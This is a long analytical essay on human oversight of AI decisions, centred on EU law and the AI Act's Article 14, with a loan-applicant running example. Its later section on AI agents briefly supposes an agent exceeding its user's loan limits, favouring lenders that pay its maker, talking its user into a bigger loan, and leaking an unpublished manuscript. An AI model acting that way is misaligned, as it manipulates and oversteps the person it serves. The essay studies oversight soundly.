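Suppose the bank's system refuses 1,000 applicants, including 80 to whom the bank would have lent if it had assessed them correctly. The employee reviews all 1,000 refusals. He corrects 30% of the 80 wrong ones, which is 24, and leaves 56 standing. He also overturns 5% of the 920 correct refusals, which is 46. The bank now has 102 errors instead of 80. These figures are invented, but they show how a reviewer with good judgment can increase the number of errors.

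He does have some judgment, since he is six times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one. The trouble is that correct refusals are so common that even a small error rate among them outweighs his successes. With the same skill, he would be more useful beside a worse machine:

| Wrong refusals by the system | Corrected by the reviewer | Correct refusals he overturns | Errors after review |
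|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 48 | 76 |
| 80 | 24 | 46 | 102 |
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 |

He reduces the total only if more than about 143 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong to begin with. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people helped where the AI was no better than they were.

He may not have failed the applicants, though. Seventy of them now have a loan, including 24 who should have had one from the start. The other 46 also got what they asked for, but those who cannot repay may be left with debts that restrict their choices for years. The bank or its other customers will bear much of the cost of the bad loans.

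A simple total also treats a wrongful refusal and a mistaken approval as equally serious. A defender of the autonomy rationale could argue that a wrongful refusal is worse, because it closes off a plan that someone was entitled to pursue. If it counts at least twice as much, the review is worth having despite the 102 errors, though at exactly twice the weighted total falls only from 160 to 158. But this argument supports granting more loans, which the bank could also do by lowering its threshold, without employing a reviewer.

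Error rates can show that a reviewer fails to protect people's opportunities, as happened to 56 applicants here, but not whether applicants had a say in the decision. If the employee reviewed the files without contacting the applicants, none of the 1,000 took part, including the 24 whose refusals he corrected. If he phoned them, let them respond to the bank's reasons and explained his conclusion, even some of the 930 who still have no loan may have gained something they can use.

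A real bank would also struggle to obtain these numbers, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The EDPS describes a technique from X-ray security screening that could help. Software inserts images of fictional threats among the real scans and shows the operator which ones he missed. A bank could add files with known mistakes, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, to the review queue and count how many its employee finds. This would at least measure how well the employee catches factual errors.

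### What would make a reviewer effective

Sterz and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same mixed research. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they judge overseers by how well they reduce risk. Three of the paper's four conditions for effectiveness (power over the system, knowledge of the facts and self-control) together make an overseer morally responsible for the result. They therefore summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce risks while taking other people's interests into account. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

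These conditions help explain failures that the term "automation bias" does not cover. The bank's employee might understand the system and have full authority, but also have to meet a profit target. Sterz and colleagues give a similar example of a personnel manager who must both invite the best candidates and correct unfairness. These roles conflict if she can only correct unfairness by inviting candidates who seem less suitable. The Joint Research Centre's findings suggest that reviewers will often put the employer's interests first. Separating the roles would then help more than further training on how the algorithm works.

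Accountability can also weaken human review. If a bank employee has to file a report when he overrides a score but not when he accepts one, he may accept scores he doubts. The bank could remove this bias by asking for brief reasons in both cases.

### Institutionalised distrust

Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, and asks how institutions can limit the damage. He distinguishes *first-degree* overseers, who can change a decision before it is made, from *second-degree* overseers, who can only correct it afterwards, for example by hearing an appeal or auditing the system's records. The employee in the original loan example is second-degree, because he reads files that refused applicants bring back to the bank. He would be first-degree if he had to approve each refusal.

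The distinction matters because the two kinds of overseer need different skills. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system must know medicine, while an auditor who checks its recommendations for bias may need statistics more than medicine.

Laux takes his remedy from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that citizens can trust democracies because democratic institutions have distrust built into them, for instance through fixed terms of office and independent courts. Laux adapts this idea into six principles:

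1. *Justification.* Organisations explain why they use a system and test whether its overseers perform.
2. *Periodical mandates.* Auditors rotate, so that they do not depend on pleasing one client.
3. *Collective decisions.* Several people decide together, which makes individual bias or corruption less damaging.
4. *Limited competence of institutions.* No single oversight body holds all the power.
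5. *Justiciability and accountability.* People can appeal and go to court.
6. *Transparency.* Organisations disclose whether human involvement is real and how well it works.

Laux expects the principles to do more about bad incentives than about lack of competence. Rotation may remove auditors just as they become experienced, and two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgment. He designed the principles mainly for public bodies, though he thinks private ones can learn from them. The EDPS warns that the principles might not work where an organisation's own norms are biased. For example, three loan officers who all put the bank first would not be much of a safeguard.

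### Rescue or replacement?

Most of this work justifies oversight by risk reduction instead of autonomy. Sterz and colleagues list human autonomy among other possible objectives of oversight and see no obvious conflict with their approach, but explicitly leave it outside their scope. The EDPS follows them in making risk mitigation the primary objective. By this standard, an employee who reviews applications succeeds if fewer people suffer harm, even if the applicants never learn that the employee exists. It also gives no reason to keep the employee if a second machine could reduce the harm further.

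Laux, however, argues that reviewers' poor performance does not justify removing people altogether, because the essence of oversight "lies in maintaining human control of technology". He names autonomy as one of several reasons for oversight. But a bank's managers can control its technology without giving applicants any control. His position preserves human authority over machines, which one sense of "human-centric" requires, but does not show that the person being judged shares in that authority.

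Parts of these proposals serve the applicant's autonomy. The appeals Laux proposes let her object on grounds she chooses, and disclosure lets her judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble. The EDPS wants organisations to explain decisions well enough for people to challenge them. It also wants organisations to collect feedback from those affected, such as loan applicants. But feedback mostly helps later applicants unless the bank also reopens the case of the person who gave it.

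The four conditions could be adapted to support the autonomy rationale more directly. To meet them, the employee would have to know what the applicant says about her situation and be willing to change his mind because of it. The applicant would need the power to start the review herself. Besides errors, the bank would have to measure how many refused applicants reached the employee, how often their information changed the result, and whether those he still refused understood why.

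## 2021–2026: Autonomy and oversight in the AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a binding law on AI whose requirements for high-risk systems included human oversight. The Commission acknowledged that it had derived these requirements from the expert group's Guidelines, but it gave a different reason for oversight. Under draft Article 14(2), oversight was meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the accompanying memorandum, the Commission explained that testing, risk management and oversight would together reduce mistaken or biased decisions in areas such as education, employment and policing. Its White Paper had introduced oversight fourteen months earlier as a protection for human autonomy.

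The Commission's decision to model the Act on EU product safety rules explains much of the change. Under those rules, a manufacturer identifies a product's hazards, reduces them and may then sell the product throughout the EU. In this model, a human overseer is a safety feature, like the guard on a saw. This approach is much better suited to preventing errors, such as a scoring system confusing two people's debts, than to giving a loan applicant a say, which she can lack even when the system works perfectly.

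### Parliament's Article 4a

The Council, where the member states' governments vote, settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Parliament wanted to add an Article 4a with six general principles for all AI systems, whatever their risk. The first, "human agency and oversight", meant that AI should serve people, respect human dignity and personal autonomy, and work in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee.

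Parliament's proposed Article 4a would have put personal autonomy into the binding part of the law, though without much force. Companies would have had to make their "best efforts" to follow its principles. For high-risk systems, meeting the Act's specific requirements, including Article 14, would have been enough, and for other systems Parliament ruled out any new obligations. The article would probably have mattered mainly for interpretation, since courts give more weight to a principle in an article than to one in a recital.

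Parliament also amended the aim of oversight. It added risks to the environment and singled out solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people, but it did not add autonomy. Singling out such decisions would have tied oversight more closely to the people they affect, such as the loan applicant. Neither addition remained after the negotiations with the Council.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
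|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of oversight | Reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | The same, plus the environment, with emphasis on solely automated decisions | Reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Respect for personal autonomy as a general principle | Absent | Article 4a | Recital 27 |
| Ban on manipulation | Subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm | Also deliberate manipulation and deception that impair informed decisions and cause significant harm | Much the same as Parliament's version |
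| Explanation for people affected by a decision | Absent | A new right | Article 86 |

The Act now has an Article 4a, but it covers a different subject, the processing of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, added this article.

### Article 14 beside recital 27

Negotiators moved Parliament's principles into recital 27 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The recital names all seven principles from the Guidelines and defines all but accountability, which Parliament had not defined either. Lawmakers call the principles "non-binding" and recommend them as a basis for codes of conduct and voluntary standards.

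The link between autonomy and oversight also became looser. In the Guidelines' requirement on human agency and oversight, the expert group wrote that supporting human autonomy "requires" AI systems to allow for oversight. Recital 27 joins respect for personal autonomy and the possibility of oversight with "and", without presenting either as the reason for the other.

Article 14 uses the word "autonomy" once, to refer to the autonomy of the AI system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, "level of autonomy and context of use". A system that operates more independently therefore needs closer oversight, regardless of how it affects people's self-determination.

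Article 14(2) also gives oversight a supporting role. Oversight matters "in particular" where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and transparency. If a bank buys a more accurate scoring system, fewer risks persist and the case for close oversight weakens, even though an applicant's claim to take part in a decision about her life would be as strong as before.

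The strictest human check in the article applies to remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers justified this in another recital by citing the serious consequences of an incorrect match, so the reason is again accuracy. They also allowed exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. These exceptions suggest that the check is not meant to protect the self-determination of the person identified, since a false match in these areas can lead to someone losing her liberty or her right to stay.

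### What is overseen, when and by whom

In 2023, while the Act was still a draft, the legal scholar Lena Enqvist examined its oversight rules by asking who has to oversee what, and when. Corrêa and colleagues asked similar questions about the final text, drawing on her analysis.

Scholars have identified three kinds of overseer in the AI Act. The *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it. The *deployer*, which uses the system professionally, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These *appointed overseers* then oversee the system. If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the bank's employee is the appointed overseer.

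The Act requires the system to enable the employee to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It does not specify exactly what he should look at, because that depends on the system. Article 14 does not oblige him to use any of these abilities in a particular case, to speak to the applicant, or to consider what she tells him.

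The Act's only requirement on timing is that oversight be possible while the system is in use. Enqvist found it unclear how long a human intervention should last and what should trigger it. The bank might have its employee examine every refusal, only refusals within five points of the threshold, or only those that applicants dispute. All three could reduce errors, but only the last lets applicants start the review.

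Enqvist also argued that transparency and oversight depend on each other, because an overseer can supervise only a system he can interpret, and a competent overseer can make its results clearer to others. The applicant benefits from this through Article 86, which lets her ask the bank to explain the system's role in an adverse decision and the main elements of that decision. The article does not entitle her to have the decision reconsidered.

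An applicant who wants a bank to reconsider its decision has to turn to the GDPR, whose rights the AI Act leaves intact. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank can comply with the Act's oversight rules and still make solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Since the SCHUFA judgment, the test has been how strongly the final decision depends on the score. If the bank employee normally follows the score, the applicant may have the GDPR's rights to human intervention and contestation, even if the employee has full authority and excellent training. Those rights give the applicant more control than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act.

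### Automation bias in Article 14

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The provision was already in the 2021 draft. The legislative history contains little explanation for including it, although Parliament had once pointed to experiments in which people trusted AI more than their own judgment.

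Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the rule for placing the duty on the provider. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer, such as a bank, controls workload, training and how it rewards its staff, all of which also affect automation bias. A provider might comply by adding a warning to the manual, which a busy employee is unlikely to remember. Laux and Ruschemeier want the rule to require effective measures. They also think deployers should share the duty, which they infer from the requirement to give overseers the necessary competence and support.

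Enforcement would be difficult even then. Awareness is a state of mind, and one mistaken decision rarely proves bias, because the employee may have misread a figure. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine the working conditions and when the employee opened and closed each file.

A court would also need to know what the right decision was, because otherwise it is hard to show that an overseer trusted the machine too much. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an employer that uses AI to select candidates for interview, where the provider treats the result as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the result is unfair by the provider's measure. Selecting one more woman would make it fair, and an overseer might reasonably consider three and four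 fair already. EU discrimination law does not require the overseer to apply the provider's 80% threshold.

Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that autonomy may have returned to Article 14 through this rule. The Act does not mention the opposite tendency, which is to reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm. Lawmakers therefore seem to mind an overseer who wrongly follows the machine more than one who wrongly overrules it. This "suggests a prioritisation of human autonomy", even if it allows some human error.

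A simpler explanation is that lawmakers wanted overseers to reduce risk and knew that an overseer who approves everything cannot do so. But even if Laux and Ruschemeier are right, the rule protects human authority over machines, not the self-determination of the person being judged. They recognise that overcorrection can violate that person's rights. For example, an employee who refuses a loan because he distrusts the system that recommended it is exercising his own judgment, but the applicant loses her shop as a result.

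*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly empirical studies of whether oversight works. An empirical test would be needed to show whether an employee who has read the warning in a system's manual notices a wrong score, since a checklist could confirm only that the manual contains the warning.

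### Fairness as the reason for oversight

Corrêa and colleagues noticed that autonomy is missing from the Act's aims for oversight, but they base their own account on fairness. They ask how well the Act supports three dimensions of fairness: non-discrimination, accountability and empathy.

Non-discrimination has the firmest legal basis. Article 14(2) refers to fundamental rights, which include equal treatment under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that overseers are expected to counteract discrimination, though the paper concedes that "this may be a high expectation". The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests it is too high, because professionals followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones.

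Accountability depends heavily on other laws, because the Act assigns duties but does not say who must compensate a victim. Some scholars fear that the Act may put too much responsibility on the appointed overseer, whom they call the weakest link. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for AI, which leaves victims more dependent on product liability and national law.

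Their example of empathy is a teacher whose student has poor marks. The teacher talks to him, learns that he looks after his siblings, and gives him more time. Article 14 does not require such a conversation, and a teacher who only checked the system's marks would not learn about the siblings. So the argument from empathy has the same gap as the autonomy rationale, since both depend on the overseer listening to the decision subject.

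The authors identify four weaknesses in the Act:

- Providers choose most of the oversight measures, although deployers know more about the setting, and the Act does not require the two to cooperate before the system goes into use.
- The Act concentrates on technical measures and says little about how a deployer should organise the work.
- It treats explanations as helpful and overlooks evidence that they can increase trust in a faulty system.
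- It does not guarantee overseers enough time.

The first weakness can prevent a sensible reform. A bank may want its employee to write down his own view before he sees the score, but he cannot do so if the software company has designed the screen to show the score first. Corrêa and colleagues recommend that providers build flexible interfaces and that deployers set out in advance when a review begins and how long it should take. They propose these measures for the sake of fairness, but the measures would also make it easier for an employee to listen to an applicant.

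### Who defends the autonomy rationale?

Corrêa and colleagues remark that scholars often justify oversight by appeal to autonomy, and cite five works, by Beck and Burri, Enqvist, Green, Koulu and Wagner. At least three of these scholars criticise oversight as policymakers have designed it, so the five citations may not show broad support.

Koulu identified the autonomy rationale in the EU's documents in order to question it. Green argues that people cannot do what oversight policies require of them, and Wagner warns about people bearing responsibility for machines they do not control. Later in their article, Corrêa and colleagues cite Koulu and Green as doubting that oversight is feasible and effective.

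The other two works are closer to neutral. Enqvist discusses oversight as a safeguard for human-centric AI and then asks what the rules leave open. Beck and Burri (2024) trace the idea from "human control", which arose in international law debates about weapons, to "human oversight" in the AI Act. Tracing the idea does not commit them to policymakers' reasons for it.

The list therefore shows that scholars know the autonomy rationale well, but it is weak evidence that they accept it. The fullest arguments for it are still those that the European Group on Ethics and AI4People made in 2018, which mainly concern the autonomy of people who delegate tasks to machines.

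### The ban on manipulation

The Act protects personal autonomy most clearly in Article 5, which prohibits certain uses of AI. In recital 29, lawmakers warn that people can use AI to manipulate or deceive others, which "subverts and impairs their autonomy". Article 14 does not state this purpose as directly.

The 2021 draft of the ban was much narrower, covering only subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, and only physical or psychological harm. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) reproduces wording that negotiators were working with by spring 2023. This version also covered deliberate manipulation and deception, and it included a test of whether a technique impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. The final Act contains that test, so autonomy became more prominent in the rules on manipulation, while the aim of oversight stayed as the Commission had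 drafted it.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) breaks the ban down into its elements. Suppose, for example, that a budgeting app earns a commission from lenders and falsely tells its users that a loan offer expires in ten minutes.

1. The app must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, and the false deadline is deceptive.
2. The technique must aim to distort the user's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
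3. It must cause her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, such as borrowing €30,000 instead of €10,000.
4. The result must be significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, and serious financial harm counts.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's guidance treats the causal link as a separate condition. Causation may be the hardest element to prove, because the user might have borrowed the larger sum anyway. However, nobody has to prove that the company intended the harm.

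The ban is stronger than the oversight requirement in two practical ways. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The maximum fine for breaching it is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for breaching the oversight rules.

But the ban does not protect autonomy for its own sake. If the app tricks someone into a slightly worse savings account, Article 5 does not apply, because the app bypassed her judgment without causing significant harm. Under Recital 29, the ban also does not cover common, lawful advertising practices. In Prunkl's terms, the ban protects authenticity more than agency, since it helps someone make her own decision about borrowing but does not help her when the bank makes a decision about her.

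When EU lawmakers wrote explicitly about threats to autonomy, they prohibited the practices involved instead of requiring human oversight of them. The Council of Europe's 2019 declaration on manipulation had likewise asked for legal limits and public debate rather than human review.

### Is autonomy already a fundamental right?

Article 14 may cover autonomy without naming it. If "fundamental rights" include autonomy, an overseer who protects those rights also protects autonomy, and lawmakers did not need to mention it separately.

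The law offers considerable support for this reading. The Charter contains no general right to autonomy, but it protects dignity, liberty, private life and personal data. In *Pretty v United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights called personal autonomy an important principle underlying the right to respect for private life, and the corresponding Charter right has the same meaning. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat individual autonomy as an essential aspect of dignity.

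The 2026 Omnibus, which also bans AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, provides the newest evidence. In recital 11, lawmakers write that such systems endanger fundamental rights, "including victims' human dignity, personal autonomy, integrity and private life". This shows that EU lawmakers can count personal autonomy among the interests that the Act's standard phrase covers, although the passage does not concern oversight.

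The rival reading is that lawmakers replaced autonomy with risk management. Parliament's Article 4a included the phrase "personal autonomy", but lawmakers moved it to a recital and labelled the principle non-binding. They also mentioned autonomy in the recital on manipulation, so its absence from the stated aim of human oversight is unlikely to be a drafting error. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur Parl and Council*, an introductory note on the Act, lists harm to health and safety and risks to fundamental rights, especially non-discrimination, among the concerns that motivated the law.

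"Replaced" is not quite accurate, though, because autonomy was already missing from the aim of oversight in the first draft, and even Parliament did not try to add it. The Commission made the change between the White Paper and the proposal, before the other institutions had a text to negotiate.

The two readings are compatible because the first concerns which interests oversight protects and the second concerns why a human should protect them. The first reading is probably right that autonomy is one of those interests. A court could rely on recital 27 to decide that a system that undermines people's self-determination poses a risk under Article 14(2). But the second reading is right that the Act justifies the human overseer as a way to reduce risk. Nothing in Article 14 suggests that a decision respects the applicant's autonomy more because a human supervised it, which is the part of the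 autonomy rationale that most needed an argument.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Unlike the AI Act, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law includes respect for autonomy among its binding provisions. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and its Article 7 requires states to adopt or maintain measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" throughout the life of AI systems.

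The convention's explanatory report describes autonomy as a capacity for self-determination and adds that people should have control over the use and effects of AI in their lives. This definition fits the loan applicant well because it includes people affected by a system as well as those who operate it.

Under the next article, Article 8, states must ensure adequate requirements for transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risks. The drafters did not derive the oversight duty from the duty to respect autonomy, and a state could respect autonomy by other means, such as a ban on manipulation or a right to contest decisions. Under separate articles on remedies and procedural safeguards, states are to give affected people enough information to challenge decisions that significantly affect their human rights.

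The convention is binding and protects autonomy without making it the reason for oversight. It is much less specific than the AI Act and leaves each state to decide which measures Article 7 requires. An applicant could not normally sue her bank under it, because its duties fall on states.

### When the oversight rules apply

The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them a few days before that date. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, recruitment and education. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

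The ban on manipulation will therefore have applied for almost three years before banks must meet the oversight requirements for their scoring systems. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until someone changes their design significantly, so some applicants may wait longer for human oversight.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it softened the general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. Article 26 sets a more specific requirement of competence and training for people who oversee high-risk systems.

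Lawmakers justified the postponement partly by pointing to delays in preparing technical standards, which the Commission had requested from the European standards bodies in May 2023. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so the standard on oversight will largely determine what providers do in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier want that standard to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. The International Organization for Standardization has also been working on guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, for organisations of all types.

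The Act also directs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The guidelines and the standards could both address questions that the article leaves open, such as how much time an overseer needs and whether the overseer should hear from the person affected. Recital 27 encourages standards bodies to take the expert group's principles into account, which gives them a reason to consider personal autonomy, but they could still decide that a stop button and a training course are enough for oversight.

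## 2019–2026: The autonomy of people who supervise or use AI

Giving a bank employee a stop button and a training course might satisfy the AI Act, but it also makes him the obvious person to blame when the scoring system he supervises makes a mistake. Under the autonomy rationale, his role is to protect other people's autonomy, although his own is at stake too. People who hand their own tasks to an AI system, by contrast, supervise it to further their own plans.

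### Liable for decisions they do not control

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are fully automated except that a human rubber-stamps their results. One of his cases is the partly self-driving car, in which the law typically required a human driver at the time. Studies he cites found that people need about ten seconds to regain basic control of the car and 30 to 40 seconds to control it adequately, by which time many emergencies are over. Wagner suggests that the driver is there to reassure the public and to ensure that a specific person is liable for an accident.

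In another case, border police use software that estimates from booking and social media data how likely passengers are to be criminals. Officers decide whom to search and can in theory ignore the software, but Wagner thinks they hardly ever do, partly because police forces use each search to test the software's predictions. EU border guards have on average twelve seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and he doubts they get much longer to assess an algorithm's results. An officer is personally liable for a search that the software effectively chose, while the developers face no comparable liability.

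The evidence in this case is thin because Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who know the system. The Court of Justice has also strengthened reviewers' formal position since he wrote. Its 2022 judgment on passenger data gives their findings precedence over the machine's.

Wagner's remaining case is Facebook's content moderators, who had a few seconds for each item. Some in the Philippines handled thousands of cases a day for a few dollars an hour, and another algorithm checked their decisions for consistency. Wagner accepts that the moderators did work machines could not yet do, but he thinks Facebook also kept them to give the impression of human agency where there was very little.

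He proposes seven criteria for telling real agency from nominal involvement:

| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation |
|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for each decision |
| Qualification | The person is poorly qualified for the task |
| Liability | The person bears heavy legal liability if the system fails |
| Support | The person gets little psychological or other help with demanding work |
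| Adaptation | The person has to adapt to the system, which should have been designed to serve them |
| Information | The person cannot see everything relevant to the decision |
| Agency | The person lacks the authority to change the decision, or hardly ever does so |

Liability is the least intuitive criterion for judging whether a person lacks control, because a surgeon bears a great deal of it and plainly controls the operation. Wagner includes it because an organisation may involve a human mainly to have someone to blame. Heavy liability is therefore a warning only alongside other signs, such as too little time. Wagner concludes that people with more agency should accept more liability and that people with little agency should not have to bear much, which fits this reading.

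He also criticises "binary liability", the assumption that either a human or a machine must be at fault. Aviation has an alternative in a 2014 EU regulation that calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for decisions that match their training and experience, but can be punished for gross negligence or wilful violations. A bank that adopted this approach would change the four-minute limit for reading a file rather than discipline its employee for missing a mistaken debt in it.

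### The moral crumple zone

Koulu notes, citing Madeleine Clare Elish, that one practical reason for keeping humans in control is that liability law requires a human to hold responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish describes how people blame a human operator for the behaviour of an automated system that the operator could barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

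Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

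French investigators listed the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news reports focused on the pilots, even though Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Elish writes, "While control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly." American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls.

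The same thing happened on the road in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, a preliminary official report found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was switched off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking away, so she deserved some of the blame, but Elish objects that blaming the nearest person hides others who may have had at least as much control.

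Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operator had no way to see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely just after a sudden, highly publicised accident. A mistaken loan refusal is neither sudden nor public, so a bank employee is more likely to be blamed for one by his managers than by newspapers. Elish studied public blame rather than legal liability, and mainly in the United States, so her cases cannot show how a European court would treat the employee.

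### What the duty costs the overseer

Wagner and Elish write more about agency and blame than about personal autonomy, but their cases suggest how an oversight duty can reduce autonomy. An employee who approves scores he has no time to question cannot act on his own judgment, yet he still has to answer for the result. If he gets into trouble only for mistakes he makes when he overrides a score, he has a strong reason to keep his doubts to himself. He also cannot protect himself by working carefully, because he has to answer for some of the software's mistakes as well as his own.

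A human supervisor's skills may also fade, as Bainbridge warned. Elish notes that such skill loss may have contributed to the crash of Air France Flight 447, because two of the pilots had flown mainly highly automated aircraft.

A sceptic could reply that no job is fully self-directed and that the employee accepted this one. Bank clerks applied other people's rules long before computers. The objection is fair about discretion, since following a lending policy at work does not stop anyone from running his own life. It is less convincing about blame. Someone who accepts a job as a credit reviewer has agreed to answer for his own reviews, but hardly for software that nobody has given him the means to check. For a moderator paid a few dollars an hour, accepting the job may be weak evidence of what he wanted.

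An employer can avoid most of this harm by giving the employee enough time, information and authority. The same duty then gives the employee a real choice at work, as the expert group promised in its Guidelines when it linked oversight to "meaningful opportunity for human choice". Wagner expects his criteria to improve working conditions as well as decisions. The AI Act covers some of these criteria, but not the one about time.

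### When the overseer's own plans are at stake

Suppose the woman who wants to open a repair shop asks an AI agent to find her a loan. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking many actions, such as comparing offers, filling in forms and writing to lenders. She supervises the agent, and the shop is her own project.

The autonomy rationale works much better here than in the bank example, because the person who can intervene is also the person whose autonomy needs protection. In the bank example, someone had to explain how the employee's power over the scoring system made the applicant more self-governing. Here, if the agent starts applying for loans twice as large as its user wants and she stops it, she takes back a decision that belongs to her. AI4People described this power to delegate decisions and take them back in 2018.

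The argument still assumes that she can supervise the agent in practice and that the agent is pursuing her aims, not somebody else's.

### Tracking and tracing

The most influential philosophical account of control over such systems comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person can be "in the loop" without having control. For example, a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on may know too little to control the attack. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

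*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would behave differently if those were different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A loan-finding agent would have the same fault if it chose cheap loans only because the comparison website happened to list them first.

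*Tracing* means that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands the system and can properly bear moral responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot should check beforehand that his equipment will let him do what he ought to. If the designers made that check impossible, responsibility may trace back to them.

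Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the human reasons a system tracks may be those of designers, legislators or policymakers, and that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. A loan-finding agent that favours lenders who pay its manufacturer may be faithfully tracking the manufacturer's reasons. Meaningful human control therefore protects the user's autonomy only if the system tracks the user's own reasons.

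Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that was closer to autonomy on this point. Fischer and Ravizza held that a person is responsible for an action only if the process behind her decision is her own, which excludes manipulation and indoctrination. Tracing replaces that condition with a requirement that someone can bear responsibility. An AI agent that gradually talks its user into wanting a bigger loan could satisfy tracing, because its designers would be responsible, even though her choice would be less authentic.

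### The secretary agent

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. Its main example is a research-group leader whose agent manages her professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour.

If she approved every action, she would be managing her own correspondence again and gain little from the agent. If she instead reviewed its overall results now and then, she might find the damage already done. She could find nothing wrong with any single action even when the actions together cause harm. For example, the agent might decline each meeting for a good reason, such as a full calendar, yet turn away mostly students over a week because they tend to ask at short notice. It might also forward an unpublished manuscript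 to six colleagues, each with a plausible need for it, and so circulate confidential work widely.

Baum and colleagues explain this with a distinction between *proximal* reasons, which concern the action at hand, and *distal* reasons, such as long-term plans, values and commitments. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still ignore its passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A human secretary learns her employer's distal reasons through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues do not think an AI agent can reliably learn them this way, so the user has to write them down before the agent starts.

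They call the result a *normative agenda*. The group leader's agenda might contain the following:

- *Purposes.* Keep the correspondence moving, and put current projects before new ones.
- *Authorisation boundaries.* The agent may decline meetings but may not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
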